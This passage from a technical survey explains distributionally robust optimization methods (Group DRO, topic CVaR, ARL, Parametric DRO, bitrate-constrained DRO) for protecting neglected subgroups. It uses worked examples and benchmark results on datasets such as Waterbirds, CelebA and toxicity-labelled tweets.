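| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

The result on CelebA is the most convincing, because the shifted training set contains no blond men with glasses and reweighting alone couldn't have prepared the model for them. Still, the hierarchical method lost 18 points there too. On the digits, Group DRO's accuracy varied by about 8 points between runs, more than the gap between the methods. On Waterbirds, the shift hurt Group DRO, which scored 94.1% without the shift when the labels were corrected. With the original labels, which are wrong for three species, it scored lower without the shift than with it.

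The hierarchical set protects against small changes in features, but it keeps the division into groups. If a neglected subgroup is spread evenly over those groups, the adversary can shift weight to it no more easily than before, unless the subgroup's features lie within ε_g of examples that already receive weight.

### Taking the tail over topics

When nobody has labelled the groups, a clustering algorithm can sometimes supply them. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* for models that assign probabilities to sentences. They measured performance by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words.

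More training text can make a language model worse. A model trained on restaurant reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. After training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, the perplexity was 43. CVaR over sentences should help with the reviews, but it focuses on the sentences with the highest loss, which are often ungrammatical or garbled, and no sensible test set would consist of them.

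Topic CVaR therefore lets the adversary raise the weight of topic z from p(z), its share of the training data, to at most p(z)/α. With α = 0.2 and ten equally common topics, the adversary puts half the weight on each of the two topics with the highest loss. Oren and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that groups text by which words occur together.

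The log loss isn't a fair way to rank topics, however, because some are harder to predict than others. The lowest average log loss that any model could reach on a topic is its *entropy*. Suppose this is 5.0 for news and 3.0 for reviews, and that the model's losses are 5.1 and 4.0. By raw loss, news is the worst topic, although the model can improve by only 0.1 there and by 1.0 on reviews. Topic CVaR subtracts the entropy H_z from each topic's average loss L_z:

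$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q(z)\,\le\, p(z)/\alpha} \; \sum_z q(z)\,\big[L_z(\theta) - H_z\big]$$

Nobody knows the true entropies, so Oren and colleagues estimate them with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. If the estimates are all too high by the same amount, the ranking of topics doesn't change. But if the simple model does unusually badly on one topic, the method underestimates the room for improvement there.

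On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding the news. It did almost as well as a version that was given the source corpus of each sentence. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by about 4 points.

Removing the topics and the baseline one at a time showed that both mattered. Without topics, the adversary could choose any sentences, and perplexity rose above 80 at α = 0.2 regardless of the share of reviews. This is much worse than ordinary training, and because most of the method stayed the same, it is some of the clearest evidence that the unconstrained adversary causes the problem. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news.

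Reviews and news are very different kinds of text, though, so ten clusters probably separate them easily. A dialect that makes up 1% of every topic would gain nothing from topic CVaR. Group DRO also needs a baseline, because if one group has more label noise than the others, its loss stays high whatever the model does, and the adversary keeps its weight on that group.

### An adversary that cannot see the labels

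Duchi and colleagues do without groups altogether. Their adversary may pick any share α of the inputs, but its weights can't depend on the label y. At each input it therefore faces the average loss over all the labels that could have occurred there. The worst case is the CVaR of this conditional risk:

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x] - \eta\big)_+\Big] \Big\}$$

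The only difference from ordinary CVaR is that the average over y comes before the comparison with the threshold.

Suppose each of 1,000 examples has one of two inputs, A or B. The correct label is 1 for both inputs, but 10% of the labels at A are wrong.

| Input | Examples | Wrong labels | Model's probability of label 1 | Log loss if the label is right | Log loss if it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
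| A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.511 | – | 0.511 |

At α = 0.1, the ordinary CVaR adversary selects the 90 mislabelled examples and 10 examples of B, for a loss of 2.12. An adversary that can't see the labels can't raise the weight of the 90 mislabelled examples without also raising the weight of the 810 correct ones, so choosing A gives an average loss of only 0.325. It therefore chooses B, where the model could improve, and the worst-case loss is 0.51.

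The two objectives also reward different changes to the model:

| Model | Ordinary CVaR | CVaR over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.12 | 0.51 |
| Probability at B raised to 0.9 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Probability at A lowered to 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Under ordinary CVaR, a better prediction at B barely lowers the objective, while an unjustified loss of confidence at A lowers it much more. With CVaR over inputs, improving the prediction at B lowers the objective, and making the prediction at A worse raises it.

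Averaging doesn't remove all the effects of noise. Once the model has learned B, the worst input is A, where the average loss of 0.325 is already the lowest any prediction can achieve. The adversary then puts its weight on an input where the model cannot improve. The baseline in topic CVaR addresses this problem. Averaging also would not help if every label at B were wrong.

### The price of smoothness

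In real data, almost every input occurs only once, so the average loss over the labels at an input is the loss on one example, and the new objective reduces to ordinary CVaR. One solution is to collect several labels for each input. With n inputs and m labels each, the estimation error for bounded losses is at most of order 1/α times the larger of 1/√n and 1/√m. But this isn't possible for outcomes that can be observed only once, such as whether a defendant reoffends.

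The alternative is to assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses and to make the adversary's weights vary smoothly. In the simplest version, its weighting function h must satisfy

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If L = 10 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, their values of h can differ by at most 0.1, so a mislabelled example can't gain much weight unless nearby examples gain some too. The method reduces to ERM at L = 0 and approaches DRO with an unconstrained adversary as L grows.

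The variant that performed best in Duchi and colleagues' simulations replaces the average excess over the threshold with its root mean square, as chi-square DRO does. It is more pessimistic than CVaR over inputs, but it performs better when the test group is smaller than the α used in training. The computation has one variable for each ordered pair of examples, or about 100 million for 10,000 examples.

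The error guarantee also requires a lot of data. With n examples and d input features, the proven error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/(d+1)). For d = 10, halving the bound takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data, whereas halving an error of order 1/√n takes four times as much. The bound shrinks slowly because the adversary's weighting function can be almost any smooth function of the inputs, and in many dimensions even a large sample leaves most inputs without close neighbours. The guarantee against underestimating the true worst case is stronger. The estimated objective is an upper bound on that worst case, up to an error of order n^(−1/4), so it is unlikely to make a model look much safer than it is.

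The simulations were also more encouraging than the theory. They added irrelevant features to the earlier line-fitting problem, which has a noisy majority and a noise-free minority. With up to 10 features, training against the smooth adversary did substantially better than ERM and ordinary DRO from as few as 500 examples. With 50 features, it needed more than 1,000 examples to beat both. However, the researchers chose L using 1,000 extra inputs with 100 labels each, which few real projects would have. They also report gains for hard or minority groups on real data about word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

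The input-only adversary covers every sufficiently large group that differs from the rest only in its inputs. This guarantee can fail if the group also differs in an unrecorded variable, such as income. Duchi and colleagues handle this by assuming that knowing the variable would change the expected loss at any input by at most δ. A group's risk can then exceed the CVaR over inputs by at most δ. Their algorithm allows less smooth weights as δ increases, and for large δ the adversary is again unconstrained. Choosing δ takes outside knowledge, because the effect of an unmeasured variable can't be estimated from the recorded data.

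### Gerrymandering and the search for neglected subgroups

A short list of groups makes estimation much easier, but a model can do equally well on all of them and still fail a large part of the population. Suppose 1,000 people divide equally into young men, older men, young women and older women, with these error rates:

| | Young | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 0% | 20% |
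| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the listed groups are men, women, young people and older people, each has an error rate of 20%. Group DRO therefore has no basis for giving one group more weight than another, yet half the population has an error rate of 40%. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods often satisfy their constraints for each attribute separately while treating combinations of attributes very unequally.

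Listing the four combinations would fix this example, but 20 yes-or-no attributes define 3.5 billion groups, far too many to keep a weight for each. Kearns and colleagues instead use a type of rule to define a rich class of subgroups, then search that class for the subgroup the model treats worst, which they call *auditing*.

Auditing turns out to be a prediction problem. Suppose a classifier approves half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guesses "approved" for the members of this group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss:

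$$0.2 \times 0.8 + (0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.16 + 0.46 = 0.62$$

The 12-point advantage is twice the group's share times the difference in approval rates (2 × 0.2 × 0.3). A large group with a large disparity therefore gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, and conversely, such a rule identifies a group with a disparity. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class of groups is in this sense equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule in the class that predicts somewhat better than guessing whenever the class contains a good enough rule.

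For many natural classes, that task is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules, and the survey describes how Kearns and colleagues use these algorithms in a game between an auditor and a learner. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and the learner adjusts the classifier in response. The game provably approaches the best randomised classifier that is fair to every subgroup in the class, provided that an algorithm can solve the learning problem in each round.

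The criterion here is equal treatment, measured for example by approval rates, rather than a low worst-case loss. But the auditor plays much the same role as the adversary in DRO, and choosing the class of groups involves the same compromise. The model in the table passes when the class has four groups, but when the class contains every subset, the worst group is a set of individual errors, as in CVaR. With a class between these extremes, the auditor protects any large subgroup that its rules can describe, even one nobody has thought of, but not one that depends on attributes missing from the data.

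## Adversaries that are themselves learned models

Kearns and colleagues let an auditor search a class of rules for the subgroup that a classifier treats worst. A DRO adversary can do something similar if its weights come from a model that trains alongside the classifier. The architecture of this *parametric* adversary determines which sets of examples it can upweight, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

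In the earlier example of four equal groups, the error rate is 40% for young women and older men and zero for young men and older women. Suppose the adversary's weights are proportional to e^(as + bt), where s is 1 for young people and −1 for older people, and t is 1 for women and −1 for men. With a = b = 1, young women receive 78% of the weight, and the weighted error rate rises from 20% to 32%. But for any a and b, the weight of young women times that of older men equals the weight of young men times that of older women. The adversary therefore can't give both high-error groups more weight than either of the other two. An extra term in s × t would remove this limit, and a separate parameter for every person would bring back the unconstrained adversary.

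### A generative model of the worst case

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a generative model as the adversary. It assigns a probability q_ψ(x, y) to every example, and its parameters ψ determine which kinds of example are likely. For text, it is a language model that reads a marker for the label, followed by the sentence. Their method, Parametric DRO, plays the game

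$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\;\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|P)\le\kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The classifier trains on real examples with importance weights, because sentences sampled from the adversary q_ψ could be nonsense. The ideal weight is q_ψ(x, y)/P(x, y), but the true probability P(x, y) is unknown. The method therefore first fits the generative model to the training data by maximum likelihood, keeps a frozen copy q₀, and uses the weight q_ψ(x, y)/q₀(x, y). If the copy gives a sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the adversary gives it 3 × 10⁻²⁰, the weight is 3. The adversary starts out identical to the copy, so every weight is 1 and the first step is an ordinary ERM step.

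Updating the adversary is harder, because keeping a large language model inside a Kullback–Leibler ball is a difficult optimisation problem in itself. Michel and colleagues replace the limit κ with a penalty of τ times the divergence. If the copy is accurate, the worst distribution under this penalty is

$$q^*(x,y) \;\propto\; P(x,y)\,e^{\ell(\theta;\,x,y)/\tau}$$

This is the exponential weighting of unconstrained Kullback–Leibler DRO. The adversary usually can't match q* exactly and has to find the closest distribution that it can represent. Closeness has two possible definitions:

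$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\Big[\log\frac{q_\psi}{q^*}\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\Big[\log\frac{q^*}{q_\psi}\Big]$$

The penalty leads to the divergence on the left. It averages over sentences sampled from the adversary itself, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy, and it requires the unknown P(x, y). Michel and colleagues minimise the divergence on the right instead. Without the part that doesn't depend on ψ, it is

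$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;\,x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big], \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell(\theta;\,x,y)/\tau}\big]$$

The adversary is trained like an ordinary language model on real sentences, with more weight on those where the classifier has a high loss. Training is more stable because the samples no longer come from the adversary itself.

Michel and colleagues call the reversal a rather crude approximation. If q* has two separate clusters and the adversary can represent only one, the divergence on the left favours fitting one cluster closely, while the one on the right favours a broad distribution over both.

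Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real examples and compute their losses.
2. Compute each example's weight from the adversary and the frozen copy.
3. Take a gradient step on the classifier's weighted loss.
4. At the same time, take a step that raises the adversary's log-probability of each example in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ), divided by an average of this quantity over recent batches.

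A small test compared versions of the method on 10,000 points from two domains, one 50 times as common as the other. Over ten runs, ERM had a worst-domain accuracy of 49.8%. With no limit on the adversary, the game always diverged. With a Kullback–Leibler limit, worst-domain accuracy was 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. The penalty and the reversed divergence together gave 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The test doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

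### Film reviews and tweets

BiasedSST is a modified version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the training set, Michel and colleagues put the distractor "so ," in front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so a classifier can score well there by checking for the distractor. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class have the distractor, so it doesn't predict the label.

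The other two datasets, DWMW17 and FDCL18, contain about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. An automatic classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. Combining the varieties with the toxicity labels gives 12 groups for DWMW17 and 16 for FDCL18, although the researchers merged groups with fewer than 100 test tweets.

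The table shows mean percentage accuracies over five runs. Only Group DRO used group labels. Parametric DRO chose its final model by testing candidates against adversaries saved during training.

| Method | BiasedSST worst group | BiasedSST average | DWMW17 worst group | DWMW17 average | FDCL18 worst group | FDCL18 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 95.1 | 53.2 | 69.4 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
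| Group DRO over automatic topics | 5.2 | 95.0 | 45.3 | 61.7 | 16.5 | 80.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 28.1 | 92.5 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

The DWMW17 result is the most impressive, because accuracy on the worst group was 16 points higher than with ERM and average accuracy did not fall. On BiasedSST, average accuracy fell by 11 points. On FDCL18, the 11-point gain is about equal to the standard deviation between runs.

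Part of Parametric DRO's advantage over Kullback–Leibler DRO on FDCL18 came from choosing the final model well. When the researchers used group labels on the validation data to choose it, Kullback–Leibler DRO rose from 17.5% to 43.1% and Parametric DRO from 30.3% to 47.6%, so the gap shrank from about 13 points to 4.5.

The adversary doesn't have to model the data well. Michel and colleagues replaced their transformer adversary with a small LSTM, an older type of language model, whose perplexity was more than four times as high. Worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 43.7% with the LSTM and 35.0% with the transformer. A weaker adversary may be less able to single out individual sentences, but the results varied too much between runs to confirm this.

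### Learning the weights directly

Parametric DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, and those that the researchers tried for images were too slow. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, drop the generative model and learn the density ratio itself. The adversary can be any network f_ψ(x, y) that outputs a single number. If u_i is its score for example i in a batch of n examples, the weight of that example is

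$$r_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_1)+\dots+\exp(u_n)}$$

The classifier minimises the weighted loss, while the adversary maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\log r_i$$

Dividing by the sum prevents the adversary from raising the loss by making every weight larger. For four examples with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10.

An example's weight now depends on which other examples are in its batch. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1 and training reduces to ERM. If the adversary gives high scores to 5% of the data, about 81% of batches of 4 contain none of those examples, compared with 4% of batches of 64. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 44.2% with batches of 64, and didn't improve further with batches of 128.

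The next table shows mean worst-group accuracies over five runs, in per cent. Again, only Group DRO used group labels.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | – | – |
| Learned ratios | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
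| Group DRO | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

On FDCL18, learned ratios came within 2 points of Group DRO, although average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.6%. Their lead over Kullback–Leibler DRO on Waterbirds was smaller than the variation between runs, and on CelebA they were 33 points behind Group DRO. CVaR did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. It had improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA in experiments that used group labels for tuning, so the lack of those labels here may explain the difference.

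The 2022 paper also tested whether a learned adversary puts less weight on noisy examples. When the researchers gave each BiasedSST label a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one, average accuracy fell by about 20 points for the unconstrained methods, including CVaR, but by about 5 for learned ratios.

A second comparison ranked the validation reviews after one epoch by adversary weight and by loss. Positive reviews with the distractor make up about 2.5% of the data. They made up 26% of the top tenth by adversary weight, so that tenth contained nearly the whole group. They made up only 9% of the top tenth by loss.

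Michel and colleagues conclude that high-loss examples tend to be individually difficult sentences. But six of the ten highest-loss reviews they print come from the two rare groups, where the shortcut fails. Five are negative reviews without the distractor, and one is a positive review with it. The label-noise test is better evidence that unconstrained adversaries choose the wrong examples.

### A linear adversary

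The adversary can also be very small. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, address cases where developers can't collect or use data on race or sex. Their method, ARL, looks for *computationally identifiable* errors, which fall in a region that some function from a chosen class can mark out. In their experiments, the adversary is a linear function of the features and the label, followed by a sigmoid that turns the result into a score f_i between 0 and 1. The weights are

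$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^n f_j}$$

These weights average 2. Multiplying by the losses and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\,\ell_i$$

The objective is thus the ordinary average loss plus an adversarially weighted one, in equal parts. This limits pessimism whatever the adversary's architecture, because every example keeps at least half of its share in ERM. For example, if the adversary gives 100 of 1,000 examples a score of 0.8 and the rest a score of 0.1, their weights are 5.7 and 1.6 respectively.

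Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, which contains law school records used to predict who passes the bar exam. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only for evaluation. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the table, DRO is the chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues, tuned for overall AUC.

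| Dataset | Overall, ERM | Overall, DRO | Overall, ARL | Lowest group, ERM | Lowest group, DRO | Lowest group, ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.823 | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL slightly improved both measures on Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS, the lowest group's AUC fell by 0.016, which the paper describes as no notable difference.

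Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels, and they also found that its groups are harder to identify. A linear model predicted race from the other data with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the size of each group, because if 90% of the people in a dataset are White, always guessing "White" is right 90% of the time.

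ARL's adversary takes the labels as input, unlike the input-only adversary of Duchi and colleagues. On the Adult dataset, adding the label to an adversary that used only race and sex raised the smallest group's AUC from 0.879 to 0.907. The standard version, which uses the label and the other features but not race or sex, reached 0.942. Only 23% of the people in Adult have the high-income label, and an adversary that uses labels can give this rarer class more weight.

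An adversary that sees the labels is also exposed to noise in them. Some wrong labels are positive on examples that look negative, and others are negative on examples that look positive. As in the example with young and older men and women, a linear adversary can raise the weight of one kind but not both. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels on Adult, ARL and DRO at α = 0.2 performed nearly equally well for women when fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. DRO became much worse only beyond that point, so the linear adversary offered little extra protection below it.

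The three methods differ in several ways:

| | Parametric DRO | Learned ratios | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's input | Text and label | Any input and label | Features and label |
| Adversary's model | Language model | Usually the classifier's architecture | Linear function |
| Limit on the weights | Kullback–Leibler penalty | Kullback–Leibler penalty | Half the total weight stays uniform |
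| Normalisation | Ratio to a fitted copy | Within each batch | Over the dataset or batch |
| Worst group compared with ERM | Better on 3 of 3 datasets | Better on 4 of 4 | Better on 2 of 3 |

None of the papers compares ARL with the other two methods, and the measures differ, so the last row doesn't show which method is best.

### What holds the adversary back

Architecture can't be the only restriction on the larger adversaries. On Waterbirds, the adversary that learns ratios is a ResNet-50, the same type of image network as the classifier, and such networks can fit nearly every training image. If f_ψ could be any function, the optimal f_ψ would be ℓ/τ, which gives Kullback–Leibler DRO with an unconstrained adversary.

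In the 2022 paper, Michel and colleagues suggest that the adversary doesn't reach this solution because both players take one gradient step at a time. They tested the idea on a small problem by giving the adversary extra steps between the classifier's updates. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and fell further when the adversary had more hidden units. With 100 steps per update, training failed to converge even with a linear adversary.

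In Parametric DRO, the adversary's slow learning probably did more than the penalty to keep the weights moderate. At the usual τ of 0.01, an example with a loss 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much extra weight in the target distribution q*, which would concentrate nearly all the weight on the hardest examples. But when the researchers varied τ from 0.1 to 0.001 and used group labels to decide when to stop, worst-group validation accuracy on BiasedSST stayed between 50.0% and 50.9%. Changing the adversary's learning rate moved it between 38.7% and 50.4%.

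It is therefore hard to predict which groups these methods will protect. The choice of the adversary's architecture is also partly a matter of taste. Michel and colleagues consider the classifier's own architecture a natural choice but use a smaller network for tweets to save computation. Lahoti and colleagues chose a linear adversary because it performed best on their small datasets, and they warn that a more expressive one may overfit outliers. A bitrate constraint limits the information in the weighting rule, whatever architecture produces it.

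### No guaranteed equilibrium and no bound for every group

Training may also miss the worst case that the adversary can represent. With neural networks, the game between the model and the adversary may have no equilibrium, which is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Even if an equilibrium exists, simultaneous gradient steps may not reach it.

In the example with young and older men and women, an adversary that starts at a = b = 0 has a gradient of zero, because young and older people have the same error rate, as do men and women. It would stay there even though large equal values of a and b would put nearly all the weight on young women and double the weighted error. Random variation between batches would usually move the adversary away, but it is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

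Restricting the adversary also gives up the CVaR guarantee. CVaR bounds the risk of every group with a share of at least α because the adversary can always choose that group's distribution, P_g. A parametric adversary may only be able to choose a distribution near it. If Q_ψ is the distribution that its weights define and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_\psi \mathbb{E}_{Q_\psi}[\ell(\theta; x,y)] \;+\; \min_\psi \mathrm{TV}(P_g, Q_\psi)$$

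where TV is the total variation distance. If the closest available distribution still misplaces 30% of the probability, the group's error rate can be 30 points above the adversary's worst case. Lahoti and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that DRO covers any group above size α, while ARL helps only groups that its adversary can identify, and that they can promise nothing for a group that leaves no trace in the features or labels.

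Losing this guarantee matters most when the CVaR bound was informative. In the earlier example with 120 errors among 1,000 people, CVaR at α = 0.1 was 100%, so the bound gave no useful guarantee.

### Adversaries that generate new data

Parametric DRO uses its generative model only to weight existing examples. More recent methods train on data the adversary generates, so the worst case can include situations missing from the training set.

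*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) lets the adversary choose any diffusion model whose training loss on the real data stays below a limit. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. Up to approximation errors, the limit on the loss bounds KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the real data and Q is the model's distribution. This divergence can stay finite when Q can produce data that P cannot, whereas KL(Q‖P), which the usual Kullback–Leibler ball bounds, would be infinite.

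In a renewable-energy prediction task with shifted test data, the method had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0288 for Kullback–Leibler DRO and 0.0450 for ordinary training. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026), introduces GAS-DRO, which extends the approach to generative models more broadly. Both papers prove convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

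These methods need access to a model's training loss. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, need only samples. They start with a fixed generator that predicts outcomes Y in the current situation x, such as the paths of nearby pedestrians. The learner chooses a decision d, such as a robot's route, and the adversary is a second generator:

$$\min_d \; \max_{\psi:\;S_\varepsilon(Q_\psi^x,\,P^x)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q_\psi^x}\big[\ell(d, Y)\big]$$

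Here P^x and Q_ψ^x are the distributions of outcomes from the two generators. The Sinkhorn divergence S_ε is a smoothed measure of how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and estimating it requires only samples.

In 200 simulated navigation tasks, the robot had 22 collisions when it relied on the original generator and 11 with the new method. An adversary that only reweighted the generated paths led to 14 collisions, too close to 11 to show a clear difference. An adversary that moved the paths freely within a Wasserstein ball led to 34, perhaps because its paths no longer resembled human movement.

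A second task was choosing how much stock to order. In rare simulated situations, the average cost above the ideal policy's fell from 22.6 to 9.0. On real retail data, the average cost fell by only 2%. GAS-DRO, which Zhang and colleagues tested as a competitor, ordered 34% more stock than the unprotected policy on the retail data, and its average cost was 39% higher. An adversary limited to what a generative model can produce can therefore still be too pessimistic.

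Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the adversary finds its best response at every step, but gradient ascent doesn't guarantee this. Their method protects decisions against forecast errors. They don't test worst-group accuracy, so whether the method would make a classifier more accurate on a neglected minority is unknown.

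## Limiting the information in the adversary's weighting rule

Bitrate-constrained DRO (BR-DRO) explicitly limits the information in the weighting rule, instead of relying on a learned adversary's architecture and slow training to limit it. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* bases this limit on the assumption that, among examples with the same label, a simple rule can pick out any real group.

### Counting the bits in a group

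Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe each of 1,000 photographs, and one feature is whether the background is land. To specify the group "land background", we choose one of 20 features and one of two values, which gives 40 possibilities and takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. "Waterbirds on land" takes one more bit for the label. If a group may combine any number of the features, each feature can be yes, no or unspecified, so there are 3²⁰ groups, and specifying one takes about 31.7 bits.

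Now take the 40 mislabelled examples from the earlier 1,000-point example. If random mistakes produced them and no feature sets them apart, the only way to describe them is to list them:

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{40} \approx 238 \text{ bits}$$

With a limit of 35 bits, the adversary's weighting rule can specify any combination of the 20 features, but fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the possible sets of 40 photographs.

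BR-DRO generalises this count with a prior π, a probability distribution over weighting rules that doesn't depend on the training data. Each rule r gives every example a number between 0 and 1. The adversary chooses its own distribution ν over the rules and weights each example by the average of r under ν. The constrained class contains all the weightings it can produce without moving ν too far from the prior:

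$$\mathcal{W}(\gamma) = \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\nu}[r] \;:\; \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi) \le \gamma \,\Big\}$$

If the prior gives K rules equal probability and the adversary commits to one of them, the divergence is log₂ K bits, which is the count above. A smaller budget allows only a partial commitment. With 10 bits and the 3²⁰ feature groups, the adversary can put about a third of its probability on one group and must spread the rest over all of them.

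The prior determines which groups count as simple. If none of the 20 features recorded the background, describing "land background" could take as many bits as describing an arbitrary set. With photographs, the features come from a neural network, so nobody can do what we did here and calculate in advance how many bits a real group takes.

### The constrained CVaR objective

In ordinary CVaR, no weight may exceed 1/α and the weights must average 1. Write each weight as r/α, so that r lies between 0 and 1 and must average α. We can replace the condition on the average with a multiplier η, which changes the adversary's objective to

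$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell] + \eta\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[r]\Big) = \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[r\,(\ell-\eta)\big]$$

An adversary that can choose any r sets it to 1 where the loss exceeds η and to 0 elsewhere, which gives the usual threshold formula for CVaR. BR-DRO restricts r to the constrained class:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{W}(\gamma)}\;\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(x,y)\,(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)\big]\Big\}$$

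For any model, this worst case never exceeds CVaR, because the adversary has fewer options. The worst case approaches CVaR as γ grows.

The CVaR guarantee still holds for groups that the class can describe. Let g be a group whose share p_g is at least α, and suppose 𝒲(γ) contains both the rule that selects exactly this group and the rule that gives every example zero. If η is at most the group's risk R_g, selecting the group gives η + (p_g/α)(R_g − η), which is at least R_g. If η is larger than R_g, the zero rule gives η. So the objective is at least R_g in either case.

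In the 1,000-point example, a classifier that always predicts 50:50 had a lower ordinary CVaR at α = 0.06 (0.69) than a good classifier (1.63), so training selected it. Suppose the adversary can select the 60 minority examples, the other 940, both or neither, but can't select part of either group. Under the good classifier, the other 940 examples have an average loss of 0.20, even with the wrong labels included, so the adversary chooses the minority, and the worst case falls to 0.29. The 50:50 classifier's worst case stays at 0.69, so training now selects the good classifier.

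### Training the adversary

The practical algorithm replaces the limit γ with a penalty. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Compute each example's loss ℓ_i and its features, which are the numbers inside the network that summarise the input.
2. Give the features and the recorded label to the adversary, which returns a weight r_i between 0 and 1.
3. Update the adversary to increase the average of r_i(ℓ_i − η), minus the penalty.
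4. Update the classifier to reduce the average of r_i ℓ_i, with the weights held fixed.

A positive threshold η gives the adversary an incentive to leave out examples whose loss is below η, because raising their weights lowers its objective. If η were 0, raising a weight would never lower the objective, since losses are never negative.

The weighting rule takes the label as an input because each benchmark group combines a label with another attribute. In the Waterbirds training set, 3,554 images have a land background, but only 56 of them show waterbirds. A rule that used only the background couldn't upweight those 56 without equally upweighting the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, the group that least needs extra weight.

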